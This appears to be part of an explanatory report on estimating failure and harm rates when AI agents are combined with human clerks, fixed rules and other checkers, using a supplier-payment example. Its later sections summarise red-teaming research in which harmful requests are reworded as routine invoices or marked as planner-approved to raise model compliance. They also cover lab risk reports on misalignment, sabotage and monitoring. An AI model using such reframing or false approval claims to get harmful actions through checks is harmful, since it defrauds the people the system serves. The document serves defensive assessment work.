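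Planted errors can also train the clerk, but training and measurement need separate drafts. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people in which 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. A third of all images were practice items with immediate feedback. When half of the practice items were cancerous, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images, though they also raised more false alarms. The company could give clerks practice drafts with frequent errors and feedback, and measure them on other drafts with rare errors and no feedback. If it later stops the practice, it can't assume the measured rate still holds.

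As in the joint tests of agent and checker, the results should be reported separately for each kind of error. Suppose a clerk who sees only the agent's summary reviews 100 planted drafts. Fifty of them look odd on screen, perhaps because the bank is in the wrong country, and the clerk misses 3 of those. The other 50 look ordinary, and the clerk misses 47. The overall miss rate is 50%, but it is 6% for the odd-looking drafts and 94% for the ordinary-looking ones.

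## Calculating a failure rate for the combined system

Once the company has tested its clerk on harmful drafts that the agent really produced, it can replace the 5% in the tempting estimate of 0.0005 with the measured conditional miss rate. If the clerk misses 50 of 100 such drafts, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.005,$$

which is one wrong change in 200 tasks, ten times the original estimate.

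Even the 50% depends on which errors the company planted. In the example, the clerk missed 6% of the harmful drafts that looked odd and 94% of those that looked ordinary, and the test contained equal numbers of each. If nine in ten of the agent's harmful drafts look ordinary, the conditional miss rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.06 + 0.9 \times 0.94 = 0.852,$$

and the harm rate is 0.0085. The planted drafts should therefore have the same mix as the agent's own errors, or the assessor should reweight the results to match it.

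A company has to estimate the conditional miss rate some other way if it hasn't run such a test, or if its agent fails too rarely to supply the drafts for one.

### Dependence levels from nuclear power

Analysts of nuclear plants often have to estimate how likely one person is to miss another's mistake, usually with little data. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst starts with *N*, the second person's failure rate alone, and chooses one of five levels of dependence on the first person. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as one formula:

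$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first failed}) = a + (1-a)N$$

Here *a* is the degree of dependence. One can think of it as the share of cases in which the first failure guarantees the second, much like β in the beta-factor model. In the remaining cases the second person fails at the usual rate. With the clerk's *N* of 0.05 and the agent's error rate of 0.01, the levels give:

| Dependence | *a* | Formula | Conditional miss rate | Harm rate |
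|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | N | 5.0% | 0.0005 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19N)/20 | 9.8% | 0.0010 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6N)/7 | 18.6% | 0.0019 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + N)/2 | 52.5% | 0.0053 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.0100 |

A stress case using the 86.4% miss rate of Anthropic's paid testers gives a harm rate of 0.0086. This isn't a prediction about a clerk, but it shows that a miss rate observed in real people would put the system close to the bottom row, even though the zero-dependence row is the tempting estimate.

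The choice of dependence level affects the harm rate far more than the clerk's miss rate does. If training cuts the miss rate from 5% to 2.5% while dependence stays high, the harm rate falls only from 0.0053 to 0.0051. Reducing dependence from high to low, without training, lowers it to 0.0010.

#### Choosing a level

In 1980 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, circulated a draft of the handbook for comment. In one of its examples, a customer gives a tax firm a believable but wrong record of expenses. The firm has nothing to check the record against, so its work depends completely on the customer's. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a forged letter is in the same position.

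Another example is a person who checks their own tax return. The check has high dependence on the original work if they repeat the sums in the same order, but low dependence if they add the columns in the opposite direction. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic check practically independent, but it doesn't help much with an ambiguous instruction, which the person will probably misread the same way again.

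The draft advises analysts to choose the higher level of dependence when in doubt, and to expect more dependence between tasks that are close together in time and between people with similar training. It also advises them to be suspicious of a very low joint failure rate when one person checks another, and to use real data on dependence instead of the formulas if such data exist.

For the payment system, complete dependence seems right when the clerk sees only the summary and the letter is a good forgery. If the clerk also sees the original letter, dependence might be moderate for misread digits but would still be complete for good forgeries. Low dependence is plausible only if the clerk compares the account with the register.

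#### How far to trust the formulas

The handbook's constants 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 are judgements. They replaced trial values of about a quarter, a half and three-quarters, which put low dependence too far from zero dependence. With *a* at a quarter, the low-dependence row in the table would be 0.0029 instead of 0.0010. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the final values, although analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

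Yang and Park also made a first attempt to estimate *a* from data on students starting up a simulated reactor. The estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each rests on only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students, and Yang and Park assumed the base error rate instead of measuring it. All eight estimates are higher than the 14% for moderate dependence, but every listed pair had at least one joint failure, which biases the range upwards.

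Their method is easy to apply elsewhere. If the agent produced *w* harmful drafts and the clerk missed *m* of them, then

$$a = \frac{m - wN}{w(1-N)}.$$

With 50 misses in 100 drafts and an *N* of 0.05, *a* is 0.47, which is close to the value for high dependence. The same formula gives an *a* of 0.86 for the 86.4% stress case. An assessor could use such a value for a similar system that has not been jointly tested, but it would still be a guess.

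*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for AI verifiers. If a verifier working independently would catch a share *q* of errors, it catches only *q*(1 − ρ) when its failures depend on the generator's to degree ρ. With *q* at 0.95 and ρ at 0.5, it misses 52.5% of errors, the same as in the high row. The match doesn't confirm the THERP formula, because the paper adopts its own formula as a modelling assumption.

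A more serious limitation for the payment system is that the NRC's draft excludes malevolent behaviour. It covers people who intend to do the right thing and sometimes fail, whereas a forger picks the cases in which both the agent and the clerk will fail. In 2021 the NRC published a newer model of how a first failure changes the context of the next action, which is closer to what happens at a handoff. Like the draft, though, it is a model of human error.

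### Why the harm rate stops at 0.01

None of the failure rates in the table exceeds the agent's own error rate of 0.01, because a clerk who only approves or rejects drafts can't create a wrong one. The company can rely on that ceiling without knowing whether the clerk's errors depend on the agent's. If it can tolerate one wrong change in 100 tasks, it doesn't need the rest of the calculation.

The ceiling no longer holds if the interface can turn a good draft into a harmful one. The full formula is

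$$P(\text{harm}) = A\,m + (1-A)\,i,$$

where *A* is the agent's error rate, *m* is the conditional miss rate and *i* is the chance that something after the agent spoils a good draft. Suppose the clerk retypes each account number and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. That adds 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.0010, which is twice the whole of the original estimate. With complete dependence, the total would be 0.011. Software that writes the approved number directly into the supplier file removes the retyping error, though the software may have errors of its own, which also belong in *i*.

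The ceiling also changes with the agent's error rate. If more forgeries increase that rate to 3 tasks in 100, the ceiling rises to 0.03.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

The ceiling is a special case of the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which give the full range of overlap between two events when only their separate probabilities are known. For failure rates $p$ and $q$ over the same set of tasks,

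$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; \min(p, q).$$

Let *p* be the share of tasks on which the agent produces a harmful draft, here 0.01, and *q* the share on which the clerk would miss one, here 0.05. The harm rate is then between 0 and 0.01. It is 0 if the clerk would fail only on tasks the agent gets right, and 0.01 if the clerk misses every harmful draft the agent produces. Testing the agent and the clerk separately on more tasks would give more precise estimates of *p* and *q* but could not narrow this range.

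The upper bound may not hold if the agent is the less reliable part. With an agent that failed on 10% of tasks, the formula would cap the harm rate at the clerk's 5%, which is valid only if the 5% holds for this agent's errors.

#### Redundant pairs and chains

Dependence has opposite effects on a redundant pair and a chain. Take two parts that each work 90% of the time:

| Outcome | Failures independent | Failures always coincide |
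|---|---|---|
| Both work | 81% | 90% |
| Only one works | 18% | 0% |
| Both fail | 1% | 10% |

In a redundant pair, where one working part is enough, full dependence raises the failure rate from 1% to 10%. In a chain, where both parts must work, it raises the success rate from 81% to 90%. The covariance between the two parts is the same in both calculations. It is added to both the chance that both parts work and the chance that both fail, and twice that amount is subtracted from the chance that exactly one works.

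This is why the same-model pairs that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured completed more missions than multiplication predicts. The assessor has to know whether a calculation is for a redundant pair or a chain, and one system can contain both. The clerk and agent form a redundant pair for catching wrong accounts, but a chain for completing a genuine change on time, since either one can delay it.

For a chain of $n$ parts with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the assumption-free lower bound is

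$$P(\text{all work}) \ge \max\left(0,\; \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\right).$$

Suppose the agent copies an account number correctly 99% of the time, the assistant displays it correctly 98% of the time and the release software writes it correctly 99.9% of the time. The lower bound on the chain's success rate is 96.9%, and multiplying the three rates also gives 96.9%. When the parts of a chain are this reliable, an assessor gets almost the same figure without assuming independence. The bound can be useless if the parts are unreliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of four parts that each succeed 75% of the time, for which the guaranteed success rate is zero and multiplication gives 32%.

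### A guaranteed floor from joint measurements

An assessor can narrow these bounds by measuring how often some of the parts succeed on the same tasks. Suppose three parts each succeed on 60% of tasks. With only those rates, it's possible that all three never succeed on the same task. But suppose the assessor also finds that each pair succeeds together on 46.5% of tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, the first part then succeeds on 600, and the second and third each succeed on 465 of those 600. These two groups of 465 must share at least 330 tasks, so all three parts succeed together on at least 33% of tasks.

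Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this reasoning into a certificate, a guaranteed minimum success rate for a system of several agents. It works in five steps:

1. Run the parts on the same tasks, and record whether each one passes or fails.
2. Calculate how often each part passes, how often each pair passes together and, if the data allow, how often each group of three does.
3. Put a confidence interval around every one of these rates. Make the intervals wide enough that all of them hold at once with 95% confidence.
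4. List every combination of passes and failures. Four parts have 16 combinations, whose probabilities are unknown but must add up to 1 and agree with the intervals.
5. Among all the probabilities that satisfy these conditions, find those that make "all four pass" as unlikely as possible.

Step 5 is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that a computer solves exactly:

$$\min_x \; x_{1111} \quad \text{subject to} \quad l_S \le P_x(\text{all parts in } S \text{ pass}) \le u_S, \quad \sum_c x_c = 1, \quad x_c \ge 0,$$

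where $S$ runs over the measured groups, and $l_S$ and $u_S$ are the ends of each group's interval. The true probabilities are among the candidates whenever the intervals are right, so the minimum can't exceed the true success rate. Nobody has to assume anything about how the parts' failures depend on each other, although the tasks themselves must be independent draws from one population.

On 717 missions with four copies of one model, the success rates for single copies and pairs guaranteed only that all four would pass at least 24.55% of the missions. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.16%. All four copies passed 53.3% of the missions. Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited number of missions. If the 14 measured rates for single copies, pairs and groups of three were exact, the true figure would be between 52.7% and 53.4%.

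In this experiment, the certificate was less useful than a simple count. All four parts ran on the same missions, so Bhardwaj and colleagues could count how often they all passed. With 382 successes in 717 missions, an ordinary lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 0.50. The linear program is worth using when nobody has run all the parts together, for example because one supplier tested the first three and another tested the last three. Bhardwaj and colleagues also rank direct observation, when it is available, above the linear program.

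The same method can put an upper bound on the harm rate of a system with several checks. Suppose the payment company adds a screening model. In separate tests on the agent's harmful drafts, the screening model misses 40% and the clerk misses 50%. Multiplying these two rates by the agent's rate of harmful drafts gives a harm rate of 0.002. But the drafts that the screening model misses could all be among those the clerk misses, so the tests show only that the harm rate is at most 0.004. Even that bound assumes that the clerk stays just as careful after learning that a model has screened the drafts.

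#### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

A common alternative is to fit a statistical model of how the parts depend on each other and calculate the joint rate from it. One standard model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, attributes all the dependence to a single hidden factor that affects every part. For the three parts above, it predicts that all three succeed on 39.2% of tasks. But the true figure could also be 33.0% with the same single and pair rates, and no amount of data on singles and pairs would be enough to determine which is correct.

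Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a system whose true success rate was 33.0% and calculated a 95% lower bound from the fitted model. The bound was at or below the true rate in only 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the margin of error around an estimate that was too high. When the simulated system followed the model, the bound was at or below the true rate in 94–96% of trials, so the method fails only when the model's assumption is false. The linear-program floor was at or below the true rate in all 1,600 trials.

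The 33.0% system is the worst case consistent with the pair rates, and a real system might be much closer to the fitted model. The company could find out only by also measuring how often all three parts succeed together.

Certifying a chain of 50 agents is infeasible because the number of combinations doubles with every part. The floor applies only to the kinds of task, model versions and arrangement of parts in the test, and it is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. A team that checks the result daily and stops as soon as it looks good will certify too many weak systems, so Bhardwaj and colleagues provide a separate certificate for continuous monitoring.

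### A checker that may be perfect

In 2012 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby described a case in which multiplication is justified. It requires a checker so simple that it might be perfect, meaning that it would never fail at its job in its whole working life. The assessor multiplies the complicated part's failure rate by the probability that the checker is *imperfect*:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{agent fails}) \times P(\text{checker is imperfect}).$$

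If the checker is perfect, both can't fail. If it is imperfect, the bound cautiously assumes that it fails every time the agent does.

The two factors can be multiplied because a hard letter can't make the rule more likely to be imperfect. A rule is either perfect or imperfect, and that doesn't change from one letter to the next. By contrast, two failures on a task can coincide, as when the agent and a clerk find the same letters hard.

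In the payment system, suppose an assessor studies the fixed rule that compares each account with the register and judges that there is a 2% chance it has some flaw. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002,$$

or at most one wrong change in 5,000 tasks. A clerk can't get the same credit, because a person will certainly miss something eventually. With a probability of imperfection of 1, the bound is just the agent's 0.01. The same goes for a language model used as a checker.

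The 0.0002 averages two possibilities, so the company shouldn't expect to see errors at that rate. There is a 98% probability that the rule lets no wrong changes through, and a 2% probability that it is flawed and up to one change in 100 could go wrong. A company that processes 100,000 changes would probably have no wrong ones, but it could have as many as 1,000. It should plan for that many, for instance by setting a daily limit on payments to new accounts.

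Several conditions have to hold:

- "Perfect" has to cover everything between the rule and the bank. If the release software can pay without the rule's approval, the 2% must include the chance of that flaw.
- The 2% has to come from evidence about the rule, such as a proof, a review of every line or tests of every relevant kind of input. Passing a few thousand ordinary tasks wouldn't be enough, since a rare flaw could easily escape them.
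- The register needs its own term, because an employee who phones suppliers will sometimes enter a wrong account. If such entries misdirect 1 payment in 10,000, the total bound becomes 0.0003.
- One misunderstanding must not affect both factors. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside some probability that both parts share a basic fault and always fail together. Even a 0.1% chance raises the bound from 0.0002 to about 0.0012.

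A thief who discovers a flaw in the rule will send more forgeries, so the agent will fail more often when the rule is flawed, and the two factors will no longer be independent. If the thief can make the agent fail at will, the only safe bound on the harm rate is the 2%. The calculation is therefore much more reliable for honest mistakes than for fraud.

### Contracts, and who verifies the assumptions

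Conditions like these are easy to lose track of when different companies build the parts. Contract-based design tries to prevent this by recording them in a contract for each part, which states what the part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. If each part's guarantee satisfies the next part's assumption, an assessor can derive a guarantee for the whole system.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose this for AI agents. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the user's instructions and the rules. The second checks whether the situation is one in which the robot has approval to act, and it blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third monitors the robot's movements. The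 system counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold:

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(\text{first}) \times P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) \times P(\text{third} \mid \text{first and second}).$$

This formula is exact and doesn't assume independence, but it needs conditional probabilities that the parts' separate ratings don't provide. When only the separate rates are known, Bensalem and colleagues use the assumption-free bound for a chain.

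One of their other bounds appears to be wrong. It adds the three pairwise joint failure rates to the chain bound and presents the result as a minimum level of safety. Suppose all three layers fail together on 10% of tasks, and no layer fails on any other task. The chain bound is 70%, and adding three joint rates of 10% gives a minimum of 100%, although the true figure is 90%. Adding only two of the three rates would give a valid minimum.

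For the payment system, the larger problem is that this calculation assumes the system works only if every part does. If the agent's guarantee holds 99% of the time and the clerk's holds 95%, the calculation gives a lower bound of 94%, as if adding the clerk had made the system worse. To count the benefit of a checker, the assessor has to write the checker's contract so that it still holds when the agent's guarantee fails. The fixed rule's contract meets this condition because it assumes nothing about the draft.

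The behavioural contracts of Bhardwaj and colleagues have a similar weak point. Four of their conditions for connecting two agents concern how the agents fit together, such as whether the first agent's output meets the second one's requirements. Multiplying the agents' success rates requires a fifth condition, that the second agent's success after a good handoff does not depend on how the first did its work. Bhardwaj and colleagues included this condition in the original framework without testing it. After measuring pairs of agents that share a model, they advise against multiplying the rates for such pairs.

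In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) attaches machine-readable safety claims to the parts of an AI system and gives formal rules for combining them. In a case study on a document retrieval system, the software automatically blocked versions that broke a safety policy. This could stop a company from forgetting a condition or connecting a part that has no supporting evidence. The rules can't correct a false claim, such as a robustness score measured on the wrong test set.

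So somebody has to verify the assumptions, and each developer can do this only for its own part. In the payment system, most of the work falls to the company that connects them:

| Part | Main assumption | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, wrong in 1 task in 100 | Real mail resembles the test mail | The company, by sampling its mail, though future attacks may differ |
| Clerk, with a 5% miss rate | The agent's errors resemble the planted ones | The company, by testing the clerk on the agent's real errors |
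| Fixed rule | The register is right, and the agent can't change it | The accounts department for the entries, and whoever controls access for the rest |
| Release software | Every payment waits for the rule | An engineer who can inspect the connected system |

A written contract would have drawn attention to the assumption in the clerk's row, but the company would still have had to test it. Some assumptions are much easier to verify than others. An engineer can confirm in an afternoon that the agent has no permission to write to the register. Estimating a conditional probability for a language model is harder, and Bensalem and colleagues list it as an open problem, partly because each step in an agent's work depends on the steps before it. Where possible, the company should build its case on assumptions that are easy to verify.

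## Testing the assembled system and keeping its rating valid

Checking each part's assumptions separately does not show how the parts behave together. The most direct way to find out is to run the whole system. For this, the payment company needs a working copy with the same models, prompts, memory, tools and queue, staffed by clerks who do the job every day. The copy should differ only in the last step, where a program records each payment instead of sending it to the bank.

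### Planting faults and swapping parts

Because only 1 task in 100 produces a harmful draft, testing with ordinary mail reveals weaknesses slowly. The assessor can speed this up by planting faults before the handoff, such as a forged letter, an outdated record in the search tool or a false note in the agent's memory. For each fault, the assessor records what the agent wrote, what crossed the handoff, what the clerk decided and what changed in the supplier file. These records show which part stopped the fault or which parts let it through.

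The assessor should then swap one component at a time. Suppose the company wants to upgrade both the agent and the assistant, and tests all four combinations on the same 2,000 forged letters, with the fixed rule switched off so that the clerk's decisions count:

| Agent | Assistant | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 400 | 100 |
| New | Old | 200 | 80 |
| Old | New | 400 | 40 |
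| New | New | 200 | 160 |

Each upgrade helps by itself, but together they make the system worse than before. This could happen if the new assistant runs the same model as the new agent and vouches for the forgeries the agent accepted. A company that changed both at once would see approvals rise from 100 to 160 without knowing why, while one that tested each upgrade only with the old version of the other part would expect an improvement.

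### Five ways to deliver a harmful request

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, ran a controlled test of this kind on a pipeline in which one model, the planner, turns a request into steps and another, the executor, carries them out. Replacing a single model with such a pipeline changes several things at once. Researchers often attribute the whole difference between the two to the pipeline, but Liu and colleagues separated the changes.

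They wrote 30 harmful scenarios, each in a plainly harmful wording and a routine one. "Transfer $5000 to attacker", for example, became "Process vendor payment per invoice INV-2026-Q3". Some requests went straight to the executor and others went through the planner. In some conditions the executor's instructions also stated that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. The table shows how often each executor complied, according to a model that judged the answers:

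| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful wording, no planner | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Routine wording, no planner | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Planner's output from routine wording | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Planner's output from harmful wording, presented as approved | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
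| Planner's output from routine wording, presented as approved | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the planner for the other three executors, and GPT-4o-mini was the planner for Claude.

For GPT-4o-mini, the routine wording raised compliance by 21 percentage points and the planner then lowered it by 23, so the first and last rows alone show almost no difference. Gemini looked safest when it received the harmful request directly, but its compliance rose by 30 points in the full pipeline.

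#### Wording

The effect of wording is the best supported. None of the separate effects in the original 30 scenarios remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues then added 84 scenarios adapted from four public benchmarks. Across all 114 scenarios, the routine wording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, but made almost no difference for Claude.

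It's less clear what this effect measures. Nothing in a request to pay an invoice shows that the money will go to a thief, so a model that complies may have no way of telling. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether the routine version of each scenario still expresses the harmful purpose. This matters less to an assessor than to a researcher, because the money is lost either way, but it affects the remedy. If the request contains no sign of harm, training a model to refuse more firmly won't help, but checking the request against the register would.

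#### The planner

The planner protected GPT-4o-mini mainly by refusing. The executor complied in 6.3% of cases when the planner refused and 78.6% when the planner produced steps. Liu and colleagues point out that 78.6% is higher than the 64.4% for routine requests without a planner, and suggest that a planner's steps can make a task more dangerous.

The evidence for that is weak. The percentages correspond to 1 case in 16 and 11 in 14, and the 95% interval for 11 in 14 is about 52% to 92%, which includes 64.4%. The planner also presumably let through the requests that looked most harmless, and the executor might have accepted those anyway.

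#### A claim of approval

Presenting the steps as approved raised compliance by 11 points for Gemini and 16 for DeepSeek, barely changed it for GPT-4o-mini and lowered it by 17 for Claude. The effect depends heavily on the wording. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues replaced the claim of approval with an instruction to evaluate the task independently, and compliance fell from 60% to 13% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek. Any company that passes work from one model to another can easily make this change, though it won't reveal a forgery that looks genuine.

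#### The pairing of models

When Gemini was both planner and executor, the full pipeline raised its compliance by 66 points instead of 30. For DeepSeek, the increase was 41 points instead of 21. With Claude in both roles, compliance fell by 14 points. Liu and colleagues tested only some of the possible pairs, so they can't fully separate the planner's effect from the executor's, but the results are a good reason to test the pair the company will use.

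The choice of scenarios also mattered. The full pipeline raised DeepSeek's compliance by 21 points on the original 30 scenarios but lowered it by 6 on the 84 benchmark scenarios, a drop that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single safety score for a pipeline does not describe a stable property of its architecture. The score combines effects that can cancel out in one test and add up in another.

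The exact rates shouldn't be applied to other systems, because the models are small or old, they had no tools, and nothing was really executed. Two other AI judges also found 13 to 28 points less compliance in the same answers, depending on the executor. The conclusion about single scores doesn't depend on the exact rates, though, and the design is easy to copy. The payment company could give the clerk the same false account number as a bare request, as a routine letter, as the agent's draft, and as a draft marked "confirmed", and report the clerk's approvals separately for each.

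### How many error-free runs are enough

The company may also want to confirm a figure such as one wrong change in 2,000 by running the system and counting failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, the company needs enough runs to make this chance less than 5% when $p$ is 0.0005:

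$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0005)} \approx 5{,}990.$$

A handy approximation is three divided by the target rate. Each failure during the test increases the number of runs needed:

| Failures seen | To claim under 1 in 200 | Under 1 in 2,000 | Under 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 12,600 | 126,000 |

As with the clerk's test, the company should plan for a few failures, because a system that makes a wrong change in 1 task in 4,000 has just a 22% chance of completing 6,000 runs without a failure.

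Planting faults reduces the number of tasks a test needs. Six thousand ordinary tasks contain only about 60 harmful drafts, which provide nearly all the evidence about the clerk. Putting 60 harmful drafts through the interface gives about the same evidence with a hundredth of the tasks. This holds only if the planted drafts resemble the agent's own errors, the agent produces harmful drafts in 1 task in 100, and nothing after the agent spoils a good draft.

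The runs also have to cover different cases. If the assessor sends the same ten letters 600 times each, the result is precise only for those ten letters. Liu and colleagues ran each of their 30 scenarios three times, but counted 30 scenarios, not 90 runs, in their significance tests.

#### Why an attacker changes the calculation

Khlaaf argues that nobody can measure the safety of software by treating its systematic failures as random. This seems slightly too strong, because a design flaw does have a failure rate if the inputs that trigger it arrive at a steady rate, as smudged invoices might. But that failure rate depends on the incoming mail as well as the software, so a criminal can change it by changing what arrives in the mail.

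Suppose the payment system always accepts one style of forged letter, and 1 in 100,000 ordinary letters is in that style. A test with 6,000 ordinary letters has a 6% chance of including one. The system will probably pass, and the result is correct for ordinary mail. But a thief who discovers the style can use it in every letter, and the system will accept them all.

Finding such a flaw may not take long. Liu and colleagues cite a public competition with 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, in which nearly all the agents broke a policy within 10 to 100 queries. The company therefore needs a separate test in which skilled attackers can see the results and try again. The effort and knowledge they needed would be more useful to report than their success rate, which would depend mostly on which attacks they happened to try. If they find nothing, that is some evidence that attackers with similar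 skill and time would also fail, but it doesn't show how likely the next attacker is to succeed.

### What the laboratories rate

The ratings that AI laboratories publish usually apply to a model or to a laboratory's own use of its models, so a company may not be able to rely on them to avoid some of this testing. OpenAI's capability levels, described earlier, apply to models, as do the critical capability levels in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

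Anthropic assesses a wider unit, a set of models together with the safeguards around them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is mainly about two models, Mythos 5 and one called Model 2. The report's argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, has separate claims for use inside Anthropic and use by customers. It also covers the monitoring, isolation and code review that surround internal use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) similarly assessed the company's "deployed models".

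The closest thing to a rating of a system of agents is the nonprofit evaluator METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assesses the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The report wouldn't tell the payment company much, because it covers the laboratories' own systems and focuses on catastrophic harm, and a misdirected supplier payment is far too small to count.

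In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) propose that designers treat each component and its interface, including its permissions, as a single unit. This would suit a company connecting parts from several suppliers. A weak executor with too many permissions may be dangerous, even though a powerful planner that can't execute anything may be acceptable. They recommend dividing dangerous combinations of abilities among components, but concede that this remains a rule of thumb because no theorems specify when guarantees for the components imply a guarantee for the system.

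#### Why the reason for a low rating matters

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR tended to agree in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

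The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

The reason for a rating matters as much as the grade to anyone who reuses it. If the risk is low because a model isn't very capable, the rating can become invalid when a better model replaces it or someone gives it better tools, even if every safeguard stays in place. A low-risk rating based on a safeguard depends on that safeguard still working. A company that connects an agent to its payment software has usually changed both the tools and the safeguards.

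A rating can also be right without good evidence behind it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR drew on much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

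Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify. A buyer can at least ask for the information such a claim would contain: the exact model version, the permissions and tools available during the test, the test cases, and the number of failures of each kind.

### What official guidance asks for

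The most specific advice on assembled systems is in a companion report on managing the risks of agents, included in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The report came out in July 2026 and drew on discussions among researchers, AI companies and government bodies. Its advice is voluntary, and it describes its findings as exploratory.

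The companion report says companies that deploy agents should test for behaviour that emerges when the agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. It says they should also reassess an agent's approval while it operates, because an agent that gathers memories and outside information may stop behaving as it did when the company approved it. Monitoring for such changes should run independently of the agent and not rely on what the agent reports about itself.

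This advice fits the evidence on handoffs and shared errors well, but it includes no standard for how many tests are enough and no method for calculating a combined rating. Casper and colleagues list multi-agent governance among the open problems. They also note that commercial secrecy can make it hard for developers to test how their products interact.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but the duties that matter most here apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. A system for paying suppliers probably isn't high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life and design it so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 72, the provider must also monitor the system after its release, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems.

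Article 25 requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, though many free and open-source components are exempt. A company can become the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The Act therefore makes someone responsible for the whole system, but it has no formula for combining the ratings of its components.

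The Act entered into force in August 2024. Under the original timetable, most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as machinery a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A company that may fall under these duties should check the current timetable.

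### Changes that void a combined rating

Khlaaf compares AI assessment with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design and not aircraft in general. A combined rating likewise belongs to one configuration. AI systems change far more often than aircraft designs, and sometimes without any decision by the company that uses them, as when a supplier updates a model. These changes would each undermine something that the payment system's rating depends on:

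| Change | What may no longer hold | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New model in the agent or assistant | The conditional miss rate | A model version stored with every draft, and a fixed set of test letters to rerun |
| New tool | The list of what the agent can do | A daily comparison of the agent's permissions with the approved list |
| New or fuller memory | The belief that one letter can't affect later drafts | A log of everything written to memory, and test letters run with and without it |
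| New data source | The resemblance between real and test mail | A count of drafts by source, with an alert for unlisted ones |
| New permission mode | The assumption that the same checks are running | A record of the mode at the start of each session and at every change |
| Higher approval load | The clerk's miss rate | Drafts per clerk per hour, time per decision, and missed test drafts |

Some changes don't require a full retest. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot that its rating also applied to future models within a specified scope. The payment company could similarly let a claim based on the fixed rule cover any agent model, as long as the agent still can't write to the register or bypass the rule. But a claim based on how often the clerk catches the agent's errors should cover only the model that made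 those errors.

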